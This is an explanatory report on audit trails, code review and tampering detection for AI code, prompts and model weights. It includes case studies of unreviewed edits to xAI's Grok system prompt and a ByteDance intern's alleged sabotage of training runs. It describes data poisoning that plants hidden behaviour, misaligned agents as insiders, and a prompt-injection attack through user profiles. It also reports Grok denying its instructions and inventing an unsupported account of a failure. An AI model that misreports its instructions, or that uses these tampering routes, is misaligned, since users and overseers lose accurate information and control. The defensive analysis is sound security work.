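# Governance controls for AI code and model deployment: audit trails, code review and monitoring for tampering

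## How a change reaches a running AI system, and what records it leaves

A chatbot or an AI coding assistant combines ordinary software with a trained model. The software takes a user's message, adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), sends both to the model and returns the answer. The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Anyone who can change the software, the system prompt, the weights or the training data can change what users receive.

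Organisations guard against harmful changes by keeping audit trails (records of who changed what and when), having someone other than the author review changes before they take effect, and monitoring for tampering. Tampering is an unauthorised or concealed change to any part of the system. It may come from outsiders or insiders. Insiders here are everyone with legitimate access, including employees, contractors, and AI agents that write and submit code. Most of these controls come from ordinary software engineering, and they fit models less well than they fit code.

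### From an edit to the running software

Suppose an engineer wants to change the filter that decides which messages a chatbot refuses. The filter's code is kept in a repository, which stores the project's files and the history of every recorded change. The engineer edits a copy of the code and saves the edit as a commit, which records the change with a stated author, a time and a link to the previous commit. The engineer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the commit to the main version.

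A colleague reviews the pull request, sees the old and new lines side by side, asks questions, and approves or refuses the change. Many organisations apply a two-person rule, so nobody can complete a sensitive change without a second person's approval. After approval, somebody merges the commit, which adds it to the main version. An improper merge is one that broke the review rules. A coding agent can take the same route from the task description to the pull request with little human help.

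Merged code must be built and released before it runs. A build pipeline, which is a series of automated steps, fetches the source code, combines it with libraries that other people wrote, and produces a package that servers can run. A release then puts the package on the servers, and users encounter the new filter.

Each stage leaves its record in a different place. The repository keeps the commit, and the platform that hosts it, such as GitHub, keeps the pull request with its comments and approvals. A good build pipeline issues a provenance record, a signed statement of what went into the package, which process built it and when. The release system should keep an audit log where the people whose actions it records cannot alter it unnoticed. An investigator has to combine all of these records to learn how a line of code reached the running system.

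SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a security framework that Google published in 2021, lists ways people can slip a change in between the stages. An engineer can get a harmless proposal approved and then add harmful code before the merge. Someone can run the official build pipeline on an unofficial copy of the source. An on-call engineer can log into a build machine to fix a fault and alter the build in progress. The usual remedies are to cancel an approval when the proposal changes, and to compare the provenance record with the expected source before accepting a package.

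A company can put system prompts and configuration settings (which model to call, which filters are on) through the same process as code. It can also keep them in a separate store that staff edit directly and the live system reads soon afterwards. This is faster, but no reviewer checks the changes. Edits to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, reached users without review.

### From data to the served model

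Weights reach a running system by another path. Staff gather data from the public web, suppliers or other models, then clean, filter and label it. A training run adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to the examples, and periodically saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint. Developers often start with an earlier model and train it further, and they may compress the result so that it costs less to run, which creates another file. Evaluators test a checkpoint, someone approves it, and servers load it. The served model, which answers users, should be the approved one, but a server can load the wrong file by mistake or because someone swapped it.

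*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), treats training as a kind of build, with data, training code and earlier models as its ingredients. It also lists ways that training differs from an ordinary build. Datasets change through copying and cleaning, often without a new version number, and are too large for people to review after every change. Training often consists of improvised steps on several systems, which no central file records. And because a run is long and expensive, many training tools let staff add new data or code while it is in progress, so there are more points of entry than in an ordinary build pipeline.

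For the last stage, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that more than one person authorise each deployment and that someone independently check the deployed model against the authorised checkpoint. The log should show who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model was meant to behave. A later investigator needs the record of intended behaviour to compare with any odd behaviour.

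The table sets out what someone could alter along both paths.

| Part | Example of an alteration | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Remove a check from the message filter | Engineers and coding agents, repository administrators, staff of the hosting platform, outsiders with a stolen login |
| System prompt | Add an instruction to avoid a subject | Anyone who can edit the prompt file or store |
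| Configuration | Switch a filter off, or call a different model | Operations staff, automated release tools |
| Build pipeline | Swap a source file during the build | Build administrators, on-call engineers, an attacker with access to the same build machine |
| Training data | Plant examples that teach a hidden behaviour | Authors of public web pages, data suppliers, labellers, staff who prepare data |
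| Weights | Overwrite some numbers, or replace the whole file | Staff and agents with access to training jobs or model storage |
| Serving software | Change messages on their way to or from the model | Engineers and administrators of the serving system |

Banerjee and Aarne name four groups with a motive to tamper with a model: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They single out executives among the insiders, because executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They consider poisoned data the main danger and direct edits to weights a lesser one, because zeroed weights are easy to spot and random noise makes the model visibly worse than its logged checkpoints. That reasoning holds for crude damage, but Chaudhuri and colleagues point to a demonstration in which researchers altered a popular model precisely enough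 to spread misinformation, and such a narrow edit may not show up in a general measure of quality. Both papers treat replacement of the entire model as a serious threat.

### The chain of commits

The best-developed audit trail on either path is the repository's history. In Git, a widely used program for keeping such histories, every commit has an ID, which is a hash of its contents. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The contents of a commit include a hash standing for every file in that version, the ID of the previous commit (its parent), the author, the person who recorded it, the times and a message. In simplified form:

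ID of commit 3 = hash(files in version 3, ID of commit 2, names, times, message)

The ID of commit 2 contains the ID of commit 1 in the same way. Git's handbook builds a three-commit history, with IDs shortened here to seven characters:

| Commit | Files | Parent ID stored inside | Commit ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | test.txt, reading "version 1" | none | fdf4fc3 |
| Second | test.txt, now reading "version 2", and new.txt | fdf4fc3 | cac0cab |
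| Third | The same two files and a folder with the old test.txt | cac0cab | 1a410ef |

If someone changes a word of test.txt in the first commit, the file's hash changes, so the hash standing for all the files changes, and the commit's ID is no longer fdf4fc3. The second commit stored fdf4fc3 as its parent, so it must store the new ID to stay attached to the altered history, and that changes its own ID. The third commit's ID changes for the same reason, even though nobody touched its files. Changing the first commit's date or correcting a spelling in its message would have the same effect.

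A forger can still recompute the whole chain with a short program, but anyone who noted the ID 1a410ef beforehand can detect the forgery by checking it again. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) confirms that checking the expected latest ID protects against this, and that rewriting an old commit breaks the signatures on signed commits after it. The paper also reports that one signed commit can have several valid IDs with identical content, so a team that blocks a malicious commit by its ID alone may receive the same content under a different ID.

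The chain is also no more secure than its hash function. LWN reported in 2025 that Git has used one called SHA-1 from the beginning. The US standards institute NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011. Git's developers plan to make the stronger SHA-256 the default for new repositories from version 3.0.

### What the history leaves out

Git copies the author's name and email address from settings that the user typed in and checks neither, so an engineer can commit under a colleague's name. A digital signature addresses this by proving that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file or statement. In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) examined 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.59%. The hosting platform added many of these on users' behalf, for instance when they edited a file in the browser. Only 0.74% of authors had signed with a personal key. According to GitHub's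 *About commit signature verification*, unsigned commits carry no warning by default, though administrators can block them. GitHub's "Verified" label also stays on a commit after the owner revokes the key.

AI agents make the author field even less informative. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how some agents commit under their own account, some add themselves as co-author, and some leave no mark. In one mathematics project, language models generated all 2,778 commits. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that Git listed 2,314 of them under human authors' accounts, and that 1,990 of those gave no sign of an agent.

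Identifying a commit's author afterwards is unreliable. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed the agents' marks from a collection of 7.8 million commits and trained programs to recognise the agents' work. Agents had made about 6% of the commits in the test, and when the best detector flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right about one time in three. Some of the apparent errors may be unmarked agent work, because the researchers used the marks to determine which commits were agents'. But detection relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, and an agent could easily be told to write shorter messages. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that agents' makers should record authorship when the commit is made.

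Administrators pose a different problem because they can replace the history itself. Git's forced push command overwrites the shared version with another one. Organisations must block forced pushes to meet the second level or higher of SLSA's *Source* requirements, but an administrator may be able to lift the block. One of SLSA's examples is an administrator who switches off a review rule, pushes a change and switches the rule back on. The commit is then in the history, but only a separate log of rule changes would show how it got there.

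Release names are easier to move than commits. A tag is a label such as "v1.0.0" attached to a commit, and Git lets people delete it or point it at different code. In *Mutating the "Immutable"*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) counted 10.2 million such alterations in about 189,000 public repositories. Most were deletions, but 626,008 were moves, and 68% of the moves led to different file contents. Many were probably honest corrections. The researchers could detect the alterations only because an outside archive, Software Heritage, had kept earlier snapshots. Once someone moves a tag, the repository no longer shows where it used to point. Git keeps a local log of changes to branches, the named lines of work in a repository, but that log does not cover tags, and Git does not share it with other copies of the repository. Git may eventually delete commits that no label or log entry leads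 to.

A repository records only the changes that someone commits to it. It has no record of a setting changed on a live server, a dataset edited in storage, or a checkpoint overwritten in place. To trace these changes, an investigator needs logs from the servers and storage systems, which may not have been kept.

### Preventing, detecting and attributing

Prevention, detection and attribution are separate jobs, though people often speak of an audit trail as if it did all three. Prevention stops a change from taking effect, as when a repository refuses any merge without a second approval. Detection reveals that a change has happened, for example by comparing today's latest commit ID with the one noted last week for code, or by checking signatures on model files for weights. Attribution ties the change to a person, a machine account or an agent, and depends on logins and keys that nobody else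 can use.

A control can do one of these jobs without doing the others. Mismatched commit IDs show that history was rewritten, but not who rewrote it. A signature identifies a key, which may have been stolen, and a signed commit can be as harmful as an unsigned one. Two colleagues who collude can get past a two-person rule, although both their names will be in the record.

In SLSA's levels for source code, level 2 requires a continuous history with evidence of who changed what, level 3 requires the platform to enforce whatever rules the organisation has chosen, and only level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change. A company can therefore meet level 3 and still let one engineer change the product alone. Even level 4 lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. This exemption suits a program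 that updates libraries on a schedule, but it fits a coding agent badly because whoever writes the agent's instructions decides much of what it does. Google enforces review even at the final step, where its servers block code that has not passed it.

### Why weights are harder than code

If an engineer deletes the line that sends messages to the filter, the reviewer sees the deletion and can ask why. Comparing a model's weights before and after a training run shows billions of small numerical differences. One weight might change from 0.0132 to 0.0129, and most of the others change too. Nobody can tell from these differences whether the model has become better at arithmetic or has learned to put faults into one customer's code. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "it is not humanly possible to analyze the weights" to predict behaviour. Engineers can work out what an ordinary compiled program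 does by taking it apart, but they can mostly only test a model on a small fraction of the possible inputs.

A hash helps once somebody has approved a checkpoint, because it identifies that exact file. It helps much less during training, because every legitimate step changes the weights, and so the hash, just as tampering would. Banerjee and Aarne note that this leaves no stable reference to check against. Saving the weights before and after each step, along with the data and random numbers used, could address this, but they expect it to require too much storage without further research. Repeating the run is not a simple substitute, because the same training does not reliably produce the same weights twice.

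Checking the data instead of the weights is also hard at scale. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. They then consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker would need to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. A reviewer approving a model therefore relies largely on indirect evidence: records of the data, code and machines that produced it, and tests of how it behaves.

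## xAI's Grok: prompt edits that skipped review

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had renamed itself SpaceXSI by the time of its *Terms of Service* (2026). Grok replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it. In 2025, its instructions caused three public scandals. xAI blamed the first two on unapproved edits and the third on old instructions that a software update had restored.

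### February: an order to ignore certain sources

In February 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 3, several X users found a new line in Grok's system prompt that instructed the chatbot to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Because xAI let users read the prompt, they could quote the instruction as well as complain about the answers.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that, according to Babuschkin, an employee had added the line without asking anyone because they thought it would help. The employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk was never involved, and that the system was working as it should. xAI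 did not name the employee, and press reports describe the episode only as brief.

Openness about the prompt exposed the edit. But by Babuschkin's own account, one person could change what Grok told users, and it took members of the public to get the change undone.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May, at about 3:15 am Pacific time, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies on X. For several hours, the account's replies to unrelated questions included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned and what happened in a wrestling match. Users noticed first, and CNBC reproduced the replies. CNBC asked Grok whether it had instructions to promote the claim and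 received a denial.

xAI gave its explanation the next day. An "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the most important admission, which is that xAI's "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". So by May xAI did have a review rule for prompts, and somebody got round it.

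xAI restored the earlier prompt, as The Decoder reported, but described the edit without quoting it. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that the company had not explained how an unauthorised person got such extensive access, or why the change initially went unnoticed. Nor did xAI say what happened to whoever was responsible. Gizmodo pointed out that the statement strongly suggested an insider without plainly saying that an employee had made the edit.

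### July: the antisemitic posts

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many observers linked the posts to the new line. Czopek (2025) set out the sequence on 10 July in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and the independent AI researcher Simon Willison guessed that day that the two were connected.

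xAI's own account, published late on 11 July, was different. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated an "upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the model sees a message. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated (retired) instructions to what Grok received. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot 16 hours after the update, which would be about 3 pm.

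xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and checking whether Grok's behaviour changed, a method called ablation. It blamed three lines that told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok echo extremist posts when it should have refused. The company removed the old code, said it had restructured the system, and promised to publish the new prompt.

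Willison then corrected his guess, because the lines that xAI blamed had never appeared in the history of its published prompts. The timing fits xAI's account slightly better, since the "politically incorrect" line was public at least a day before the update. But xAI may not have deployed the line on the day it was published, and nobody outside the company could check either explanation. An update in Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* adds an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all when similar changes do not push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, the prompt only triggered the behavior, and the underlying weakness was in the model's training.

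### What became of the three promises

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to have a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts at once, and this was sometimes useful. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. It also searched the web when asked for its surname, found the "MechaHitler" joke and repeated it. On 15 July xAI announced that it had changed the prompts, and Willison could link to the commits and quote the new wording, including a rule that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. That November,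 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight companies, xAI and Anthropic, published the prompts of their main chatbots. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the tools its model can use.

xAI later slowed or stopped publishing its prompts. At the end of May 2026, the *grok-prompts* page on the tracking site SourcePulse dated the repository's last commit to six months earlier and classed its maintainers as inactive. xAI may have left every prompt unchanged for those six months, but that would be a marked change of habit. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think of system prompts, reproduces a series of edits that xAI made to one Grok prompt within a single week.

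The promise of extra checks is harder to assess. xAI did not call the July update unauthorised. If nobody reviewed it, xAI broke its promise within two months. A reviewer may instead have approved the code change without seeing which instructions it would bring back, in which case xAI kept its promise but users did not benefit. That month, a congressional task force asked xAI which checks it had put in place since May. Its letter also mentions Holocaust denial by Grok after the 14 May update (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

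By 2026 there was still little public evidence of how xAI reviews prompts. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists system prompts as a safeguard and insiders as a security threat. Its section on security measures covers encrypted weights, restricted access and monitoring for theft, but does not mention review of prompt edits. xAI did not answer the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the index found no detailed specification of how Grok should behave. Without one, outsiders have no agreed standard for deciding whether a strange answer is a fault or reflects xAI's policy.

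In July 2025 xAI noticed the problem itself, which was an improvement on February. But if staff saw the replies in the morning and the bot ran until about 3 pm, at least three hours passed before anyone switched it off. In August 2026, users put abusive statements about Musk in their X profiles and asked Grok to repeat them. This attack used Grok's input and needed no edit to the system prompt. The posts came down quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, but xAI issued no formal statement and the only explanation came from Grok. Grok's explanation is poor evidence because a chatbot has no access to the logs that would show what went wrong, and can produce a plausible story without them.

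### Why the public repository did not match production

Git's chain of commit IDs protects the history that xAI published, but in July 2025 its servers were using instructions that nobody had committed to the public repository. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison concluded that staff were copying prompts into the repository by hand and that this was "clearly not adequate for the job".

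The mismatch misled careful readers. The repository looked complete, so they focused on the "politically incorrect" line and had no way of knowing that other instructions were in use.

Even a faithful copy of the files would not show exactly what the model receives, because xAI wrote them as templates in a language called Jinja. When a user sends a message, software evaluates the conditions in the template and fills in the blanks. In Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese copy of the files from May, the template includes a sentence about searching the web unless a setting turns search off, and a passage about remembering past conversations only if another setting turns memory on. These two settings allow four different prompts from one file, and ten such settings would allow 1,024.

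The prompt also varies because its template has blanks that are filled in for each user. In late 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. An attacker could therefore write a post with hidden instructions that applied only to users in one country. No public file could have shown the finished prompt, because it was different for every user. Other software can also add whole paragraphs that the template does not mention, as the July update showed.

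Some people check the prompt by asking the chatbot to recite it. In July 2025, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, reported that it refused. Willison first took this to mean xAI was becoming less open, then added that a display fault might explain it. He also warned that Heavy might recite a prompt it had found by searching the web.

### Why prompts escape the controls on code

When staff edit prompts directly on a live system, the changes skip the automated tests that can stop faulty code, though an ordinary software test would not catch an unwise sentence anyway. Companies also value the speed of direct edits. Adding a line to the prompt is the fastest way to fix a chatbot that embarrasses its owner, as xAI's changes of 15 July illustrate, and a slow approval process would delay the fix.

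Ordinary review also works less well on prompts than on code, because a reviewer can read every word of a prompt and still not know what the model will do with it. The instruction to reflect a post's tone and context looks benign, and xAI needed experiments to establish that it was doing harm. Reviewers therefore need to see sample answers as well as the changed lines.

Many companies require staff to have prompts reviewed but don't enforce the rule in software. xAI's statement in May suggests that it did the same. If its servers had rejected any prompt without a recorded approval, as Google's servers reject unreviewed code, whoever edited the prompt would have had to defeat that check or forge an approval.

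### What would close the gap

Willison suggested updating the public repository automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. This would prevent forgotten updates, but the company could still run a prompt from somewhere else. It would be safer if the servers could load prompts only from the reviewed repository.

The software that assembles each prompt could then work as follows:

1. It collects the fixed pieces of text for the current settings and computes a hash of each.
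2. It compares these hashes with a list of approved pieces, which no one can change alone.
3. If a piece is not on the list, it uses the last approved prompt and alerts the staff on duty.
4. It logs the pieces, the settings and a hash of the finished prompt, so that an investigator can later reconstruct what the model received.

This would have blocked the edit of 14 May unless the editor could also change the list. It would have caught the July update only if xAI had removed the old instructions from the list when it retired them. User text, such as names and posts, cannot have approved hashes, so the software would have to label it as material to read, not as instructions. Models sometimes follow instructions in text labelled this way, as the August 2026 attack illustrates.

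Approval should also depend on how the model behaves with the new text. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* recommends treating prompts like models, by releasing a change to a few users first and using measurements to decide whether to withdraw it. If xAI had tried the May edit on 1% of replies, or on a fixed set of everyday questions, answers about South Africa to questions about baseball would have been hard to miss. A subtle political slant would be harder to see. *Don't Change My View* (2025) explores auditing for ideological steering, using the original Grok 4 prompt and a version rewritten to reflect a conservative Christian worldview.

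Outsiders would still have to trust that xAI's servers follow the procedure, unless the company also offered technical proof of what it is serving.

### When the editor is senior

xAI used the word "unauthorized" for the May edit, and Babuschkin stressed in February that the employee had asked nobody. Both explanations assume that someone at xAI could have given permission. A line telling Grok to ignore critics of Musk would have had the same effect on users if a manager had approved it.

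Musk has openly asked for changes to Grok's answers. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning" (WUSF, 2025). Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. In September 2025 The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper found that xAI had repeatedly adjusted the public version in favour of conservative positions, sometimes directly after Musk complained. Replaying old prompts is a good way to isolate the effect of their wording, but it misses any instructions the reporters did not have.

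None of this shows that Musk ordered the February or May edits. Babuschkin denied that Musk was behind the February edits, xAI named nobody for those in May, and Fortune (2025) wrote in July that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes to the prompt.

An edit can be unauthorised because the company's leaders did not want it, or because it skipped the required procedure. An owner can make an unauthorised edit only in the second sense, and only if the procedure applies to everyone and the software enforces it. A useful log would therefore name both the person who asked for a change and the person who typed it, and the second approver would need enough independence to refuse. Controls on senior staff are rare, and Anthropic's plan to record all its AI development work is one attempt to create them. Users cannot see an undisclosed change whether or not it was approved, so a public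 record has to include the edits that the company's leaders wanted.

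## ByteDance: an intern accused of sabotaging training runs

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with its researchers' training runs. According to former colleagues, the researchers spent months looking for faults in their own work and equipment. The runs were internal research, whereas the chatbot Grok's answers were public, so users noticed its altered prompts within hours. Tian admits stopping another intern's programs but disputes most of the other allegations. An appeal was still pending in October 2026.

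### What ByteDance confirmed, and what the court decided

The story first spread in October 2024 through posts on Chinese social media alleging that a trainee had planted code in a cluster of GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Fortune (2024) reported claims that the sabotage caused up to $10 million in damage and that an employee attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing.

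ByteDance responded on 19 October, confirming that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, as translated by Futurism. The intern worked in the commercialisation technology team, which develops advertising technology. ByteDance said its commercial projects, online services and large language models were not harmed, the South China Morning Post reported. According to TechNode (2024), the company also said it was an exaggeration to claim, as posts online had, that the incident affected 8,000 GPUs and caused millions of dollars in losses.

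According to an internal notice of 5 November, quoted in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Tian wrote and altered code to attack the team's training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reported that ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. The company also wanted a public apology.

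The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg, which read the ruling. *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), relays Bloomberg's account. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so reports that list the wages separately may count the same money twice. The court rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), and ByteDance appealed. The judgment is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the court doubted the size of the loss, its cause or something else.

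### Tian's account and his former colleagues' account

Tian gave his version on a podcast on 12 October 2026, days after news that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company. Within 13 hours, a long statement by former colleagues appeared on GitHub, with five named people vouching for it. The table compares both accounts with ByteDance's notice.

| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
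|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in some ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze jobs | Altered a shared model file and training software, and stopped parts of jobs |
| Who suffered | A research project in his team | One other intern | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
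| Why | Unhappy with the sharing of resources | The other intern was taking colleagues' GPUs and stopping their jobs | His own project was short of GPUs |

LlamaGen was a small image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. Goku, which ByteDance started in April 2024, was a large video-generation project. The former colleagues allege that Goku's runs at first stopped every day or two and later had trouble running for even three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle monitored the runs around the clock. Tian was in the troubleshooting chat and attended some of the meetings, and the statement accuses him of changing his code during the search to avoid detection.

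凤凰网 checked three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on Goku, so they were in a position to know but are also parties to the dispute. 凤凰网's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on their allegations. Tian's account also has problems. ByteDance's notice covers two months, not ten days, and 虎嗅网 points to a widely shared 2024 screenshot in which he appears to blame someone else for the changes. Tian denies ever blaming anyone else. ByteDance insiders said he had gone to the police to complain of false rumours, while Tian says he wanted the police to find out who had written the posts.

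### How the team traced the changes

According to the former colleagues, the breakthrough came on the morning of 30 July, when a team member examining a faulty machine found that someone had edited its copy of PyTorch, a widely used set of programs for training models. The edit affected the order in which a model sees its training data. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. When the team leader asked Tian why, he said he had wanted to study the code.

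The next day, another colleague found files in Tian's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. The team put its other work aside and compared the files with months of unexplained faults. ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian. He says he explained everything and apologised at a large online meeting at the end of July.

The login records show that Tian was on the machine, but not that he made the edit. The files in his directory strengthen the case considerably, though on a loosely run cluster an administrator could have put them there. The former colleagues also reproduce a commit from March, apparently Tian's, with code for damaging the text model that LlamaGen relied on. If the commit is genuine, the evidence was in ByteDance's own repository for months before anyone looked. Since the author's name on a commit can be faked, the hosting platform's login records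 would also help establish who submitted it.

### Why sabotage looks like bad luck

Large training runs often fail. 虎嗅网 cites Meta's Llama 3 paper, which reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on 800 GPUs should be interrupted about every 63 hours.

Goku ran on about a hundred machines with several hundred GPUs, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026). The article relies mainly on the former colleagues and includes details that other reports lack. On a cluster of that size, a failure every day or two would have seemed unlucky but not alarming. A failure every two or three hours would be roughly 25 times the expected rate. A bad network switch or a faulty software update could also cause failures that often, so even that rate would not point to a culprit.

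Training runs can also produce bad results without crashing. In the spring of 2024, LlamaGen's images reportedly kept coming out as noise, and its lead researcher spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system. This was sensible, because new methods often fail when the idea is poor or a setting is wrong.

The alleged changes resembled these ordinary problems. Faults occurred at irregular intervals, and a machine that failed in a group could pass its tests alone. The measurements in the logs looked normal because the altered software was producing them. The change to the data order also made failures impossible to replay. Training software normally shuffles its data using a recorded number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same order. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) explains that the altered version used the current time instead, so the order was different on each attempt.

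Code review would have caught little of this, because most of the alleged edits were to software installed on the machines, a model file in shared storage and jobs that were already running.

### Permissions and records

Tian's defence is evidence of weak permissions. He says that another intern, who had administrator rights, stopped colleagues' jobs, and that he was able to stop that intern's jobs in return. The program that assigns GPUs to jobs can prevent both by letting only a job's owner and a few operators stop it. It can also enforce each person's share of the GPUs, which would have removed the grievance Tian says he acted on.

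Everyone on the team should have read access to shared software and model files, but very few people should have write access. Researchers need to modify their tools, but they can do so in a private copy that affects only their own jobs. This takes some extra storage and is less convenient.

Each run also needs a record of the code's commit ID, any uncommitted edits, the settings and seed, the list of data files, and hashes of the installed software and every model file the run loads. The record should also name the machines, the person who started the job and anyone who stopped it. A separate launching program should compute the hashes at the start, because altered training software could report false ones. It should do this on every machine, because a single altered machine can ruin a run on a hundred. File dates are a poor substitute for hashes because they can be reset. The former colleagues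 allege that Tian's scripts restored the original dates after replacing files, but the hashes would still have changed.

Hashes of checkpoints catch a narrower set of problems. If the system hashes each checkpoint when saving it and checks the hash before loading it, any change to the file in between will be detected. But the check will still pass if corrupt training software produced a bad checkpoint before it was hashed.

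Checkpoint hashes could have settled another of the former colleagues' allegations. They say the image generator Tian offered for daily testing in 2024 was PixArt, an open-source model, rather than the model he was supposed to be training, and that the word "City" was silently added to every request. Testers had wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background. The engineers who installed the generator received it as a sealed program and could not read its code. If they had loaded the model themselves from a checkpoint listed in a run record, they would have known which model they were testing.

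Login and storage logs should go immediately to a system that no cluster user can edit, even one with administrator rights on their own machine. At ByteDance, the team got its first lead from login records that had survived, but only after someone had found the altered file by chance. Analyzing such records centrally, as Anthropic is attempting to do, could detect tampering earlier.

### Comparing a failed run with its re-run

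Suppose an image model produces only noise, as LlamaGen's reportedly did, and the team has a full record of the run. The team repeats the first 2,000 steps from the recorded inputs, replacing a few things at a time. The figures below are invented. A lower error is better, and healthy runs of this model end with an error between 0.41 and 0.44.

| Run | Machines and installed software | Text model file | Error |
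|---|---|---|---|
| Failed run | Original | Shared copy | 0.71 |
| Re-run 1 | Original | Shared copy | 0.70 |
| Re-run 2 | Different machines, clean installation | Shared copy | 0.71 |
| Re-run 3 | Different machines, clean installation | Fresh download | 0.42 |
| Re-run 4 | Original | Fresh download | 0.43 |

Re-run 1 fails in the same way, so the cause is not a temporary fault. Re-run 2 still fails on clean machines, which points to the code, data, settings or text model. Re-run 3 changes only the text model file and succeeds. Re-run 4 succeeds on the original machines, so the file explains the whole failure.

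The team then compares the hashes of the two files, which should be identical, and finds that they differ. This still does not prove sabotage, because a copying error would also change the hash, but the pattern of differences can help distinguish the two. A copying error usually damages or cuts off part of a file. The former colleagues allege that someone mixed random noise into the LlamaGen file's weights and then rescaled them to their original overall size, which is hard to do by accident. The storage log should show which account last wrote to the file.

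In practice the team would compare the hashes first, since that takes minutes. LlamaGen's researcher eventually downloaded a fresh copy, and the problem went away, but at the time nobody found out what was wrong with the old one. Comparing the two files might have exposed the alleged sabotage before the problems with Goku began.

The alleged change to the data order would have been just as easy to detect. The team could have started the same job twice with the same seed and compared the first hundred training examples. A difference in order would have meant that something was overriding the seed.

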